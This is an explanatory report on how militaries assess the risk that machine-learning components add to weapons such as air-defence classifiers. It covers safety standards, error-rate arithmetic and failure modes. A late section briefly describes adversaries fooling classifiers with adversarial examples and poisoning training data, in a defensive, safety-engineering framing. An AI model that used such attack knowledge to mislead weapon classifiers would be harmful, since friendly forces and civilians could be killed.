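# Quantifying the risk of AI components in military weapon systems

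## What the risk assessment of a weapon covers and where machine learning enters

A risk assessment of a weapon estimates the harm it could accidentally do to its users and to anyone else they did not intend to hurt. Militaries assess hazards ranging from unstable propellant to a launcher that fires while a technician is working on it. The older assessment methods are poorly suited to machine learning software, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by an engineer. Such software now recognises targets, steers munitions and advises commanders, so the assessment has to estimate how much risk it adds.

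Risk here means the severity of a possible harm together with its probability. Analysts often multiply the two. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that kills ten people and a one-in-a-hundred chance of an accident that kills one both come to 0.01 expected deaths. A commander may not regard those as the same risk, which is a reason to keep both figures. The US military safety standard, Military Standard 882E, grades severity and probability separately before combining them. A probability also means little unless it is given for a stated unit, such as one shot, one flying hour, or the whole service life of the system.

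Safety engineers also distinguish between hazards, mishaps and failure modes. A hazard is a condition that could lead to an accident. The US military calls the accident itself a mishap, meaning an unintended event that causes death, injury, damage or loss. A failure mode is a distinct way in which a component can do the wrong thing. If the recognition software in an air-defence battery labels a friendly helicopter as an enemy one, the wrong label is the failure mode. The hazard is that a friendly aircraft is now on the target list of a battery that is ready to fire. A mishap occurs only if the battery fires and hits the helicopter.

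Learned software accounts for only a few of a weapon's hazards. In the glossary of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), weapon safety rules cover occupational illness and environmental damage as well as unintended death and injury.

### Two kinds of loss

Harm to friends or civilians is a safety loss, while failure to hit the enemy is a loss of effectiveness. People understandably confuse the two because the same soldiers can die either way. If an air-defence battery lets a missile through and it kills people on the base, that is a loss of effectiveness, because the enemy killed them on purpose and a mishap is by definition unintended.

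A risk assessment needs to account for unintended engagements and mission performance separately because it is easy to improve one at the expense of the other. A battery that never fires will never shoot down a friendly aircraft, but it will also fail its mission. The Department of Defense directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It expressly rules out achieving the lowest possible risk by never engaging any target.

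The same glossary defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. This includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. A recogniser can therefore identify a target correctly and a safety loss can still follow, for example if the target is parked beside a school. The directive's causes of failure are just as broad. They include coding errors, bad human-machine interaction, jamming, decoys, supply-chain tampering and situations nobody anticipated, so an estimate that covered only software bugs would omit most of them.

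There is also risk without the component. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a firefight in Afghanistan in August 2009 in which radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to the same conclusion. Ramos, who led the platoon, authorised them to fire, and they fired on the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. One incident can't establish an error rate for human judgement, but it shows why an assessor has to compare the risk with the component to the risk of whatever would have done the job otherwise.

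### What a learned component is

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. For example, an engineer who wants to sort aircraft by rule might write one that labels an object hostile if it flies faster than 300 metres a second and sends no identification signal. Anyone can read that rule, point out that a fast friendly jet with a broken transponder would satisfy it, and test it at 299 and 301 metres a second. To build a learned component for the same job, the engineer collects thousands of recorded aircraft, each with its correct label, and runs a procedure that adjusts a large set of numbers (the weights) until the output mostly matches the labels.

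Inspectors can examine a trained component's data, training code and weights, but they will not find a line of code for handling a broken transponder. Usually no single weight represents speed or a missing signal, so reading the weights tells inspectors little about how the component will treat an aircraft unlike those in the training data. Most of the evidence has to come from running the component. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists as a difficulty that the performance of black-box software or AI components is unknown in untested scenarios.

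The contrast is partly one of degree, since a rule set with ten thousand entries is also hard to follow. "AI" in a military document may mean either kind of software. The guidebook, for example, covers both AI built from complex programming rules and AI built by machine learning. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes the same change in decision-support software, which militaries have used since the 1970s. Early versions ran on intricate decision trees, and developers have since moved from writing rules towards training on data. An assessor who reads that a weapon "uses AI" therefore still has to find out which kind it uses.

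A machine-learned component does not have to keep learning once the weapon is in service, because developers can freeze its weights beforehand. Lundgren and Wood (2026) argue in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that a system able to alter its own program in real time almost certainly could not go through the testing that weapons need before fielding.

### Where learned components sit

Target recognition is the most familiar use of machine learning in weapons. Wood and colleagues describe deep-learning models (networks with many layers of weights) that pick out weapons, soldiers, tanks and aircraft in live sensor feeds. If such a model is wrong, the weapon or its operator receives wrong information about what is out there.

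In guidance, a learned component steers the munition towards a target that somebody has already chosen. Wood and colleagues discuss "last mile targeting" for weapons that have only limited autonomy or that lose the link to their human operators. Even if the target was chosen well, the munition can home in on the vehicle next to it. In navigation, a learned component estimates the weapon's own position, for example by matching camera images of the ground to a stored map when jamming has cut off satellite positioning. An error in this estimate can send the weapon to the wrong place even if every other part works as designed.

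Battle-management advice is the furthest removed from firing the weapon. The software merges reports from many sensors and may rank courses of action or nominate targets. Wood and colleagues give the example of Palantir's MetaConstellation, which combines data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors and social media. Learned models detect and track objects in the data, and users can set rules that trigger an alert. An error in such advice can affect a weapon only if a person acts on it. How much protection this gives depends on the person, and Wood and colleagues list automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine's output, among the common objections to these systems.

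All these uses are current. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials working on ten Pentagon AI projects. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the projects' tasks included identifying targets automatically, processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions.

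The rules also cover advice software less thoroughly. Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapon systems, and the test guidebook excludes human decision aids that do not physically act. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that fuses sensor feeds and selects targets should be treated as a weapon system in its own right. A risk estimate should include any wrong recommendation that can lead to a missile launch, however the software is classified.

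### Counting a classifier's errors

Many of these components are classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. A classifier with two categories, enemy and not enemy, can make two kinds of error. A false-hostile error, which is classifying a friendly or civilian object as an enemy target, threatens safety. A missed-target error, which is failing to classify a real enemy target as one, reduces effectiveness.

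Take an invented test in which a camera-based recogniser sorts 1,000 vehicles:

| True identity | Labelled enemy | Labelled civilian | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy vehicle | 90 | 10 (missed-target errors) | 100 |
| Civilian vehicle | 18 (false-hostile errors) | 882 | 900 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

*Accuracy*, the share of all labels that are correct, is (90 + 882) / 1,000, or 97.2%. *Precision*, the share of "enemy" labels that are correct, is 90 / 108, or about 83%. *Recall*, the share of real enemies that the recogniser labels "enemy", is 90 / 100, or 90%.

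Accuracy is the figure most likely to appear in a sales brochure, but it is probably the least useful of the three here. A recogniser that labelled every vehicle civilian would score 90% on this test and never find an enemy. Accuracy also gives the same weight to mistaking a civilian vehicle for an enemy one, which could kill a family, as to letting an enemy tank escape.

Precision depends on the mix of vehicles, even though it looks closer to what a safety assessor wants. If the same recogniser faces 100 enemy vehicles among 9,900 civilian ones, it still mislabels 2% of the civilian vehicles. This produces 198 false-hostile errors against 90 correct detections, and precision drops from 83% to about 31%. The drop comes from a change in the operational profile, which is how often each kind of input or condition occurs in real use. A precision figure from a test with a different profile is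 therefore weak evidence of precision in the field.

A safety calculation requires the false-hostile rate, which is the number of errors per friendly or civilian object, here 18 / 900, or 2%. An assessor can calculate it from all three standard measures if they come from the same test, but not from any one of them alone or from precision and recall together. If the 18 false-hostile errors had come from 9,000 civilian vehicles instead of 900, precision and recall would be the same, but the false-hostile rate would be 0.2%.

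Designers can also trade one type of error for the other. A classifier typically produces a score, and somebody picks the threshold above which a score counts as "enemy". Raising the threshold generally reduces false-hostile errors and increases missed-target errors. Because both error rates depend on the threshold, an assessor should want both rates at the threshold that users will have.

### What US policy requires

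Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Such a system is *operator-supervised* if operators can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A *semi-autonomous* system engages only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

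The definition does not depend on machine learning. Lundgren and Wood point out that it covers missile interceptors that have existed for decades, and even purely mechanical devices. A semi-autonomous weapon, meanwhile, can contain many learned components, since the directive lets it use autonomy to identify, track and prioritise targets as long as the operator still chooses the target. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, notes that some fielded weapons are technically able to run without an operator and are semi-autonomous only because of policy. A weapon's legal category is therefore a poor guide to how much learned software it contains.

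Weapons in both categories must go through rigorous verification and validation (V&V), which checks that a system meets its specification and does what its users need in practice. They must also go through realistic test and evaluation (T&E), the trials and analysis a military uses to judge a system before and after fielding. These processes are meant to provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as anticipated against an adaptive enemy, keep engagements within the time and area its commander intended, and be robust enough to minimise failures. For systems with AI, testers must verify and validate that the AI is as robust as its design requires. Later changes to the system require further checks.

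The directive does not say how much confidence is sufficient, and it contains no error rate or probability. Under it, the under secretary for research and engineering oversees work towards "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" and the writing of concrete, testable requirements for all the *non-AI* elements of these weapons. For the AI, the corresponding paragraphs refer to guidance on test practice and requirements that implement the department's ethical principles. The directive therefore requires testing but leaves others to set the pass mark, most noticeably for the AI, where setting one is hardest.

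This version of the directive dates from 25 January 2023 and may be replaced. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and called for yearly reviews afterward, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary to ask how the new text would prevent friendly fire, both from the weapons and from targeting recommendations. The 90 days ended in early September, but no replacement appears to be public. Lundgren and Wood still quote the 2023 definition in a draft dated 3 November.

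In January 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now also uses the name Department of War (Congressional Research Service, 2026), issued a strategy to become "an 'AI-first' warfighting force", as quoted by NPR. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that month that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". His claim is hard to check because it compares the size of two risks that nobody has measured.

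### An invented air-defence system

The calculations in the following sections all use one invented example. An air-defence system has a learned classifier that sorts radar tracks into hostile and friendly. A track is the series of radar returns that the software attributes to a single flying object. The system will meet 50,000 friendly tracks over its service life. When the classifier labels a track hostile, the system prepares to engage it and fires an interceptor unless an operator vetoes the engagement. The interceptor destroys its target 80% of the time, whether the target is hostile or friendly.

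Under Directive 3000.09, this would be an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system. New autonomous weapons normally need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. A system like this one could skip that review if it defended a staffed base against sudden or massed attack and engaged only materiel (equipment, not people). The V&V duty would still apply.

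The setting is fairly easy for a classifier. Ramos, who opposes autonomous weapons in close ground combat, accepts that they may work in structured airspace, where there is little clutter to confuse the sensors. The description still omits how often the classifier labels a friendly track hostile and how often the operator catches the mistake.

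## Rating risk under the military safety standard

With both of those missing figures, an assessor could calculate the probability that the example system ever shoots down a friendly aircraft. Military Standard 882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), sets out how to turn that probability into a rating. It covers any military system and binds a contractor when the contract calls for it. Under the standard, engineers list the hazards, rate each one, choose ways to reduce its risk and check that they worked. Someone with enough authority must then accept the remaining risk before the system exposes anyone to it.

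### From severity and probability to a rating

Severity has four categories, and a hazard belongs in a category if it meets any one of that category's criteria. The standard also has a matching scale for environmental damage.

| Severity | Harm to people | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or harm that may put at least three people in hospital | $1 million to $10 million |
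| Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day | $100,000 to $1 million |
| Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no working days | Under $100,000 |

Shooting down a friendly aircraft with its crew is catastrophic, the highest severity category. A single death is enough for that category, so losing a helicopter with one pilot is rated the same as losing an airliner with 300 passengers. Losing an uncrewed drone worth $12 million is also rated catastrophic. An assessor who wants to distinguish these losses has to record the difference outside the rating.

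Probability has six levels, which the standard describes in words. "Remote", for instance, means unlikely but possible during the life of an item. An appendix adds numerical bands as an example that programmes need not follow, though they must document whatever numbers they do use. Combining the two scales gives the risk level:

| Probability of the mishap | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
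|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable: from 1 in 100 to just under 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional: from 1 in 1,000 to just under 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote: from 1 in 1,000,000 to just under 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable: under 1 in 1,000,000 | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

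The sixth level, "eliminated", is for hazards that can no longer occur at all. Training and warnings can never earn it.

Suppose the example system has a probability just below 1 in 1,000 of shooting down a friendly aircraft at some point in its service life. The standard classifies that probability as remote, and a remote catastrophe as a serious risk. At exactly 1 in 1,000, the probability would be occasional and the risk high. The remote band is also so wide that a system with a probability of 1 in 900,000 would get the same "serious" rating, although it is roughly 900 times less likely to shoot down a friendly aircraft.

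The standard leaves the choice of unit open, and this choice matters even more. A lifetime probability of 1 in 1,000, spread over 50,000 friendly tracks, is 1 in 50 million per track. An assessor who rated the hazard per track would call it improbable, and the risk would drop to medium. If the military bought twenty batteries and rated them together, the probability would be close to 2%, which the standard classes as probable, and the risk would be high. The danger from each battery is the same in all three cases.

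### Who accepts the risk

The standard allows a risk in any cell of the matrix to be accepted. It defines acceptable risk as whatever the appropriate authority is willing to accept without further mitigation, and a separate acquisition rule, Instruction 5000.02, names that authority. Under the 2015 edition of the instruction, only the service's acquisition executive, its most senior buying official, could accept high risks. A programme executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes, could accept serious risks, and programme managers could accept medium and low risks. A representative of the people who will use the system must also formally agree to accept any serious or high risk.

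In the example, how senior the person accepting the risk must be depends on whether the estimate is above or below 1 in 1,000. A programme office therefore has a reason to prefer an estimate just under that line. This need not involve dishonesty, since estimates of such rare events usually leave room for judgement. If mishap reports or user feedback later show that a risk is higher than its rating, the standard requires someone to accept it again at the new level.

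### The separate route for software

The probability scale does not work well for software. The Department of Defense concedes in the standard that finding the probability that a single software function will fail is "difficult at best and cannot be based on historical data". Engineers can count failures across thousands of pumps of the same design, but most weapon software exists in one version written for one purpose. The standard therefore replaces the probability scale with one that rates how much control the software has.

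Engineers give each safety-significant function a *software control category* according to how much the software can do before anything else can stop it. They combine the category with severity to get a *software criticality index*. The index then fixes the *level of rigor*, meaning the set of analysis and test tasks that the programme must carry out. For a catastrophic hazard the scheme looks like this:

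| Control category | What the software can do | Criticality index | Analysis required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Control hardware with no possibility of safe intervention | 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Control hardware, but with time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene | 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issue commands that a person or another system must complete, with independent backups | 2 | Requirements, architecture and design |
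| 4. Influential | Inform an operator who need not act to prevent a mishap | 3 | Requirements and architecture |
| 5. No safety impact | Nothing that affects safety | 5 | None |

Indices 1 to 3 also require in-depth safety testing, while index 4 requires only safety testing. Less severe hazards generally get less demanding indices. For example, autonomous software that could cause only a marginal mishap has index 3.

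The air-defence system in the example fires unless an operator vetoes the engagement. The classifier belongs in category 2 if the operator has enough time and a reliable way to intervene, and in category 1 if the missile leaves before anyone could reasonably react. The index is 1 in both cases. If the design is changed so that the operator must approve each engagement before the system can fire, the software can no longer complete the command by itself. The classifier can then move to category 3 and index 2, provided that the independent backups exist, and the programme no longer has to analyse the code.

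The safety standard and Directive 3000.09 use "semi-autonomous" differently. The standard applies the term to the veto version, which is an operator-supervised *autonomous* weapon under the directive. The approval version is closer to what the directive calls semi-autonomous.

This procedure does not produce a failure probability. The criticality index measures how much work the software needs, and the standard explicitly distinguishes it from an assessment of risk. Once the tasks are complete, engineers judge their confidence in each function and include that judgement in the overall risk assessment. An appendix suggests grading any remaining software defect by counting the barriers between it and a catastrophic or critical mishap. The risk is high if no independent interlock remains, serious if one interlock or human action remains, medium if two remain, and low if three remain.

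Suppose testing shows that the example classifier mislabels one type of friendly helicopter. The operator's veto is the only barrier left, so the standard rates the risk as "serious". The matrix gave the same rating to a lifetime probability just below 1 in 1,000, but here nobody has estimated a probability. The operator counts as one barrier whether they are alert with three sources of information or exhausted with a single screen.

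A rating of "high" can be just as uninformative. If a programme leaves out any of the tasks for index 1, the standard requires it to record the software's contribution to risk as high. The programme manager then decides whether to pay for the missing work or ask for acceptance of a high risk. A high rating given for this reason records unfinished work, whatever the quality of the software.

### What the prescribed tasks reveal about learned weights

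The standard only outlines the tasks. It refers engineers to the 2010 *Joint Software Systems Safety Engineering Handbook* and to AOP-52, NATO's guidance on software safety for munition-related computing systems. The services' software safety authorities added an implementation guide in 2017. AOP-52 is narrower than 882E, which covers every kind of hazard in every kind of system. 882E supplies the rating scheme and cites AOP-52 for help with the software analysis. The edition of AOP-52 cited in 2012 predates the spread of deep learning in weapons, so it is unlikely to contain a method for inspecting learned weights.

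Three tasks provide much of the assurance that conventional software is safe. In requirements tracing, engineers link every safety requirement to the code that implements it and to a test of that code. In code review, they read the program to find mistakes. In structural coverage analysis, they measure how much of the program's logic the tests have exercised. *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy and Sivapragasam, 2021) gives modified condition/decision coverage as the kind of code-level analysis that index 1 calls for. It requires testers to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

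Three tests exercise the whole logic of the earlier hand-written rule, which classifies a fast object as hostile if it sends no identification signal. A fast, silent object should be classified as hostile. A slow, silent one should not, which shows that speed matters, and neither should a fast one that sends the signal.

A neural network's code contains hardly any decisions of this sort. The program multiplies the inputs by the weights, adds up the results and repeats this layer after layer, so a single radar track runs nearly every line. A handful of tracks could reach full coverage. They would almost certainly do so even if someone replaced the trained weights with random numbers, which would make the classifier useless.

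Code review has the same limitation, because the reviewer can confirm that the multiplication is correct without learning whether the weights distinguish a helicopter from a missile. Tracing fails at an earlier stage. *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kroll and Berzins, 2022) points out that traditional software safety depends on an explicit specification of what the software should do in each situation, whereas in AI systems the specification is often implicit or inferred from examples. "Label friendly helicopters friendly" is a valid requirement, but no particular weight implements it.

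The tasks are still worth doing. They can catch a program that feeds the classifier speeds in knots when it was trained on metres per second, or one that swaps the hostile and friendly labels on the operator's screen. The standard also covers the weights, because its definition of software includes computer data. But safety testing is the only task it prescribes that reveals much about them, and the standard does not specify how many tests to run or what error rate to accept. Nagy and Sivapragasam note that testing every possible input is possible in theory for some designs, but that the computing time makes even small systems almost impossible to analyse this way.

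### Lowering the component's autonomy

The Naval Ordnance Safety and Security Activity, the Navy office that certifies weapons as safe, funded Nagy and Sivapragasam's work. Their team invented a system in which two robots deliver hazardous packages to one particular person, with a neural network guiding each robot over the last stretch. Delivering a package to the wrong person counted as a catastrophic mishap. The team then ran the Navy's usual hazard analyses on the system.

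Severity, control category and criticality index come out the same whether or not a function is learned. But the engineers judged that the tasks required for index 1 were probably impossible to complete for a learned function. They concluded that, unless new analysis methods arrived, the most effective remedy was to make the learned function less important to safety, by reducing either the severity of the possible mishap or the software's control over it. For a catastrophic hazard, they recommended aiming for control category 3, where the index is 2 and code analysis is no longer compulsory.

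This led to six recommendations. The first three have developers establish whether a function is really learned, whether conventional code could do the job, and whether the function has to be autonomous. A developer who wants autonomy must document whether a human or conventional technology could check the component. The other three add questions to the more detailed hazard analysis, mainly about corrupted inputs and how well the training data represent real use.

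The change of category lowers the risk on paper, but its effect on the actual danger is less certain. The veto and approval versions of the air-defence system use the same classifier, which mislabels the same friendly tracks in both. If operators approve nearly everything the system proposes, the number of friendly aircraft lost will hardly change. (How often operators catch such errors is a separate question.) Yet the programme has dropped the one task it could not do, and leaving out a task for index 2 is recorded as a serious risk instead of a high one.

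The engineers had avoided the hardest requirement for the classifier, but Index 2 also still requires analysis of the design and architecture. Their list of open questions includes what such analysis means when even the developer has a limited understanding of how the network works.

The proposal is much more convincing when the added check is independent of the classifier. Category 3 assumes redundant sources of safety information and a response within the time available, but an operator who sees only the word "hostile" on a screen has no second source. A separate circuit could provide one by blocking a launch at any aircraft that gives a valid friendly identification signal. It would work however badly the classifier performed, although it could not protect a friendly aircraft whose transponder had failed. The standard's order of preference for safety measures also supports an independent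 check, because it ranks engineered features above procedures and training. It advises against relying on procedures, training, signs and protective equipment alone when a mishap could be catastrophic.

Requiring approval can also make a battery less effective, because a crew facing twenty missiles at once may not have time for twenty approvals. If the crew can switch approval off in an emergency, the assessor should rate that mode separately, and the classifier then returns to index 1.

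### Whether the usual rating fits at all

The Navy engineers kept the standard's scheme and tried to move learned components to an easier part of it. Devoid and Middendorf go further in *System Safety Process for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Uncrewed Systems*, arguing that learned components cannot use the traditional combination of severity and probability. They say that the probability of a misclassification is hard to determine, and that a misclassification is itself a source of hazard that may contribute to another hazard. Both work for A-P-T Research, a safety-engineering firm, and have a commercial interest in the claim because the remedy they present is the firm's own process.

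A classifier with frozen weights will normally give the same radar track the same label every time, so the part of the argument that rests on AI software returning different outputs for the same input applies only to some systems. With such a classifier, the assessor doesn't know which tracks will turn up or which of them it will mislabel. The point that one hazard can lead to another also applies to systems without AI. Engineers have long traced how a stuck valve, which is not itself an accident, could lead to an explosion. The standard assigns severity and probability to the mishap at the end of such a chain of events, and a wrong label can be one of those events.

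The difficulty of finding the probability remains a serious objection. The best reply is that a classifier is in one respect easier to measure than conventional software, because testers can show it thousands of labelled tracks and count the mistakes, much as they would count failed pumps. In the slides for their talk *Functional Hazard Analysis (FHA) and Subsystem Hazard Analysis (SSHA)*, Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards (2021) liken a learned component to a trained person, who is expected to succeed most of the time, and note that the comparison does not hold for traditional code. On this view, the standard's reason for not using software probabilities applies less to the classifier than to the hand-written program around it.

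Devoid and Middendorf partly accept this. They write that assessors can sometimes use the success rate from testing as a probability in the risk assessment, but warn that even a slight change in operating conditions can alter that rate significantly. Their position is therefore closer to the Army's than their opening claim suggests. DSIAC's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI Enabled Mission Software Applications* announces a talk from the Army Aviation and Missile Command's safety office. The announcement describes a risk assessment process that can accommodate new technologies as long as its techniques and criteria change.

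The reply seems right about the principle. Severity and probability still describe the risk of shooting down a friendly aircraft, whatever kind of software mislabelled it, so the matrix can be used for a learned component if there is a sound estimate of the probability. But a measured error rate applies only to the test conditions, and a few thousand test tracks are far too few to establish a rate of 1 in 50 million per track.

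### The unfinished revision

According to *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023), Air Force Materiel Command drafted a successor to the standard, 882F, in January 2021. The cover letter called the existing guidance on machine learning and AI "woefully lacking". The draft brought AI into the software safety process and defined some tasks for contractors. It was also meant to include an AI criticality index, presumably a counterpart to the software one, but the index and the matrix behind it were still under development.

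The draft did not become the standard. Later in 2021, the Pentagon set up a joint working group to consider a wider set of options, including revising 882E or cancelling it in favour of a civilian standard. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a technical team had found 62 gaps in the standard and ranked them by priority. Their slides do not list the gaps, some of which may be minor, so it is unclear how many concern AI. DeLuca and Vega said the Air Force would prepare 882F in increments if the working group recommended it and the Defense Standardization Council approved.

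The Pentagon issued Change 1 to 882E in September 2023 as part of its plan to reduce civilian harm. Three weeks later, Green, giving his own views at a conference, still said 882E had no guidance on AI.

No issued version of 882F appears to be public as of December 2026. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists Change 1 as the most current version, and a Department of the Air Force (2026) safety supplement dated 1 May still cites 882E. The Department of Defense's web page *System Safety Engineering* lists updating 882E as the working group's task. Analysts therefore have no official 882F position on AI to apply, only the 2021 draft and its unfinished index.

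Programmes can already use tailored matrices under 882E if their service formally approves them, and the standard's guidance is that tailored software tasks should at least match the originals. Green describes one candidate for the extra tasks, a set of fourteen that Nagy developed for AI functions, running from requirements to testing. A programme chooses which of the fourteen to apply based on the level of confidence it wants. Like the tasks they would supplement, they build confidence in a component, but a programme that completed all fourteen would still need to estimate the component's error rate.

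## Finding the ways a learned component can fail

Evaluators need to know which errors to look for before they can estimate an error rate. Running the air-defence classifier on recorded tracks could show that it confuses helicopters with drones, but not what happens after a radar upgrade or once the enemy has learned to make a missile look friendly. At least eight failure modes matter for a learned component in a weapon, and safety engineers have several methods for working out how each could arise in a particular system.

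### Errors on familiar and unfamiliar inputs

*Ordinary misclassification* is a wrong label on a familiar kind of input. It happens because different objects can produce nearly identical sensor readings. A slow friendly helicopter and a slow enemy drone may give overlapping radar returns, so some of each will be misclassified wherever the threshold is set. Better training reduces these errors but can't remove the overlap.

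During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system misidentified a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18 as hostile and shot them down. The Washington think tank CNAS (2017) attributes both incidents to a mix of human and machine failures in a highly automated system. A learned classifier could make the same kind of false-hostile error.

In testing, ordinary misclassification appears as a fairly steady error rate, but the average can hide a much higher rate on some types of input. The recogniser in the invented vehicle test mislabelled 18 of 900 civilian vehicles, or 2%. If 15 of those errors were among 50 lorries, the error rate would be 30% for lorries and about 0.4% for the other civilian vehicles.

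*Distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions in training or testing and the conditions in use. If half the civilian vehicles in the next town are lorries, the same recogniser will mislabel about 15% of civilian vehicles, even though its weights have not changed. *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) distinguishes several forms. In covariate shift the inputs change, as when a battery moves from the desert to a coast where waves clutter the radar picture. In prior shift the mix of correct answers changes, as when a war begins and hostile tracks become common. In concept shift the meaning of an input changes, as when an ally joins the war flying the same model of jet as the enemy.

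Shift is hard to notice in service because the classifier keeps producing labels as usual, and nobody knows the true identity of every track at the time. Operators may see an unexplained rise in hostile labels, or engineers may find that recent radar data no longer resemble the training data. Kroll and Berzins expect any data-driven system to do worse in the field than in tests, since a finite data set can't cover an open world. That is a sensible default, although a test made up mostly of hard cases could underestimate performance in the field.

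*Misplaced confidence* is a high score on a wrong label. A classifier with only two categories must put a flock of birds or a newly bought allied drone into one of them. The score may be high because it reflects which side of the learned boundary the object falls on, not whether the training data contained anything like it. Raising the score threshold therefore removes few of these errors.

*Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021) opens with a fictional scene on a destroyer. The watch officer's screen reports an inbound missile and names its target, with "95%" beside the name. The ship's AI shoots the missile down while the officer is still on the phone to the captain. The officer can't tell from the screen whether such reports are right 95 times in 100. Testers can check by grouping test tracks by score,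 since about 95% of the tracks that score 95% should be hostile. The result holds only for tracks like those in the test.

### Faults in the training data

*Gaps and label errors in the training data* are a particular problem for militaries. Johnson (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence Systems*, explains that some military data are classified, some were never saved, and some will not exist until someone runs a simulation, war game or fleet exercise. If an exercise included few low-flying helicopters, a classifier trained on its data will label them by whatever features they happen to share with other aircraft.

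Training data recorded in exercises is also prone to label errors. Friendly jets often play the enemy, so engineers who kept the exercise labels would train the classifier to treat their own side's jets as targets.

Engineers can find a gap in the training data by counting the tracks by aircraft type and altitude. A systematic label error is harder to find, because the test tracks often come from the same exercise as the training tracks and have the same wrong labels. A classifier that reproduced the error would score well. Engineers therefore need to check the labels against an independent record, such as flight logs.

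### Interference by an enemy

In *deliberate deception*, an enemy shapes what the sensors receive so that the component gives the wrong answer. Decoys and camouflage are much older than machine learning, but neural networks are also vulnerable to *adversarial examples*, which are inputs an attacker crafts to produce an output the developers did not intend. An enemy might try to make an incoming missile look friendly or provoke a battery into firing at an airliner.

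Berzins (2021) reported in *Weapon Systems Safety When Deploying AI Technology* that no published defence against adversarial examples was yet viable. One software toolbox alone contained fifty ways of generating them. The project developed a defence that outperformed earlier ones, but still listed the problem as an open question. Tests on recorded tracks reveal little about this failure unless the recordings include attacks, so finding it requires adversarial testing, in which a team tries to fool the component.

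*Poisoned data* are training data that an enemy has corrupted, either by breaking into where they are stored or by controlling what the sensors record. In a scenario from Cruz and colleagues, drone swarms repeatedly fly past a destroyer without attacking, and its software learns to treat swarms as harmless, so it does not recognise the threat when a hostile swarm arrives. The team points out that an enemy could send the harmless swarms on purpose. If the model's weights are frozen, this works only if engineers later retrain the model on recordings of those flights.

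A poisoned classifier can perform normally on clean test data. Investigators are more likely to find evidence of poisoning in the history of the training data, including who collected them, who could have altered them and which tracks came from airspace the enemy controls.

### Faults that arrive with installation

*Mismatch with sensors or other software* can occur even if every part meets its own specification. Suppose the radar's supplier issues an update that smooths tracks more heavily. The radar works as designed, but the classifier now receives smoother tracks than those it was trained on, and its error rate may jump on the day of the update. Replaying old recordings would not reveal the cause, because they contain tracks from the old radar software.

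The problem predates machine learning. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on software and military accidents, discusses a Patriot system that failed to intercept a Scud missile. A small timing error had grown over about 100 hours of continuous running, so the radar looked in the wrong place. The article argues that accidents are more likely if operators can give feedback only during final testing, when it is too late to change the basic design.

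*Loss of accuracy from compression* occurs when engineers shrink a model to fit the small processor in a missile or drone. A common technique stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 32, which cuts the memory to a quarter but rounds the weights. The rounding may raise a friendly track's score from 0.89 to 0.91, past the 0.90 threshold for labeling it a target. Overall accuracy can stay almost the same even when the model mislabels a rare aircraft type much more often. Testers can find these errors by running the same tracks through both versions and comparing the labels for each track.

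### Checking the training pipeline

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the individual parts of a system. Engineers write down how each part could go wrong, what would follow and how they would notice. For a learned component, the "parts" should include the steps that produce the weights. A few rows for the air-defence classifier might look like this:

| Step | What could go wrong | Effect | How to notice |
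|---|---|---|---|
| Collect tracks | Few recordings show friendly helicopters at low altitude | False-hostile errors concentrate on those helicopters | Count tracks by type and altitude, and compare the counts with expected use |
| Label tracks | Analysts mark friendly aircraft with broken transponders as hostile | The classifier gives too much weight to a missing signal | Compare a sample of labels with flight logs |
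| Split the data | Pieces of one flight go into both the training set and the test set | The measured error rate is too low | Search both sets for the same flights |
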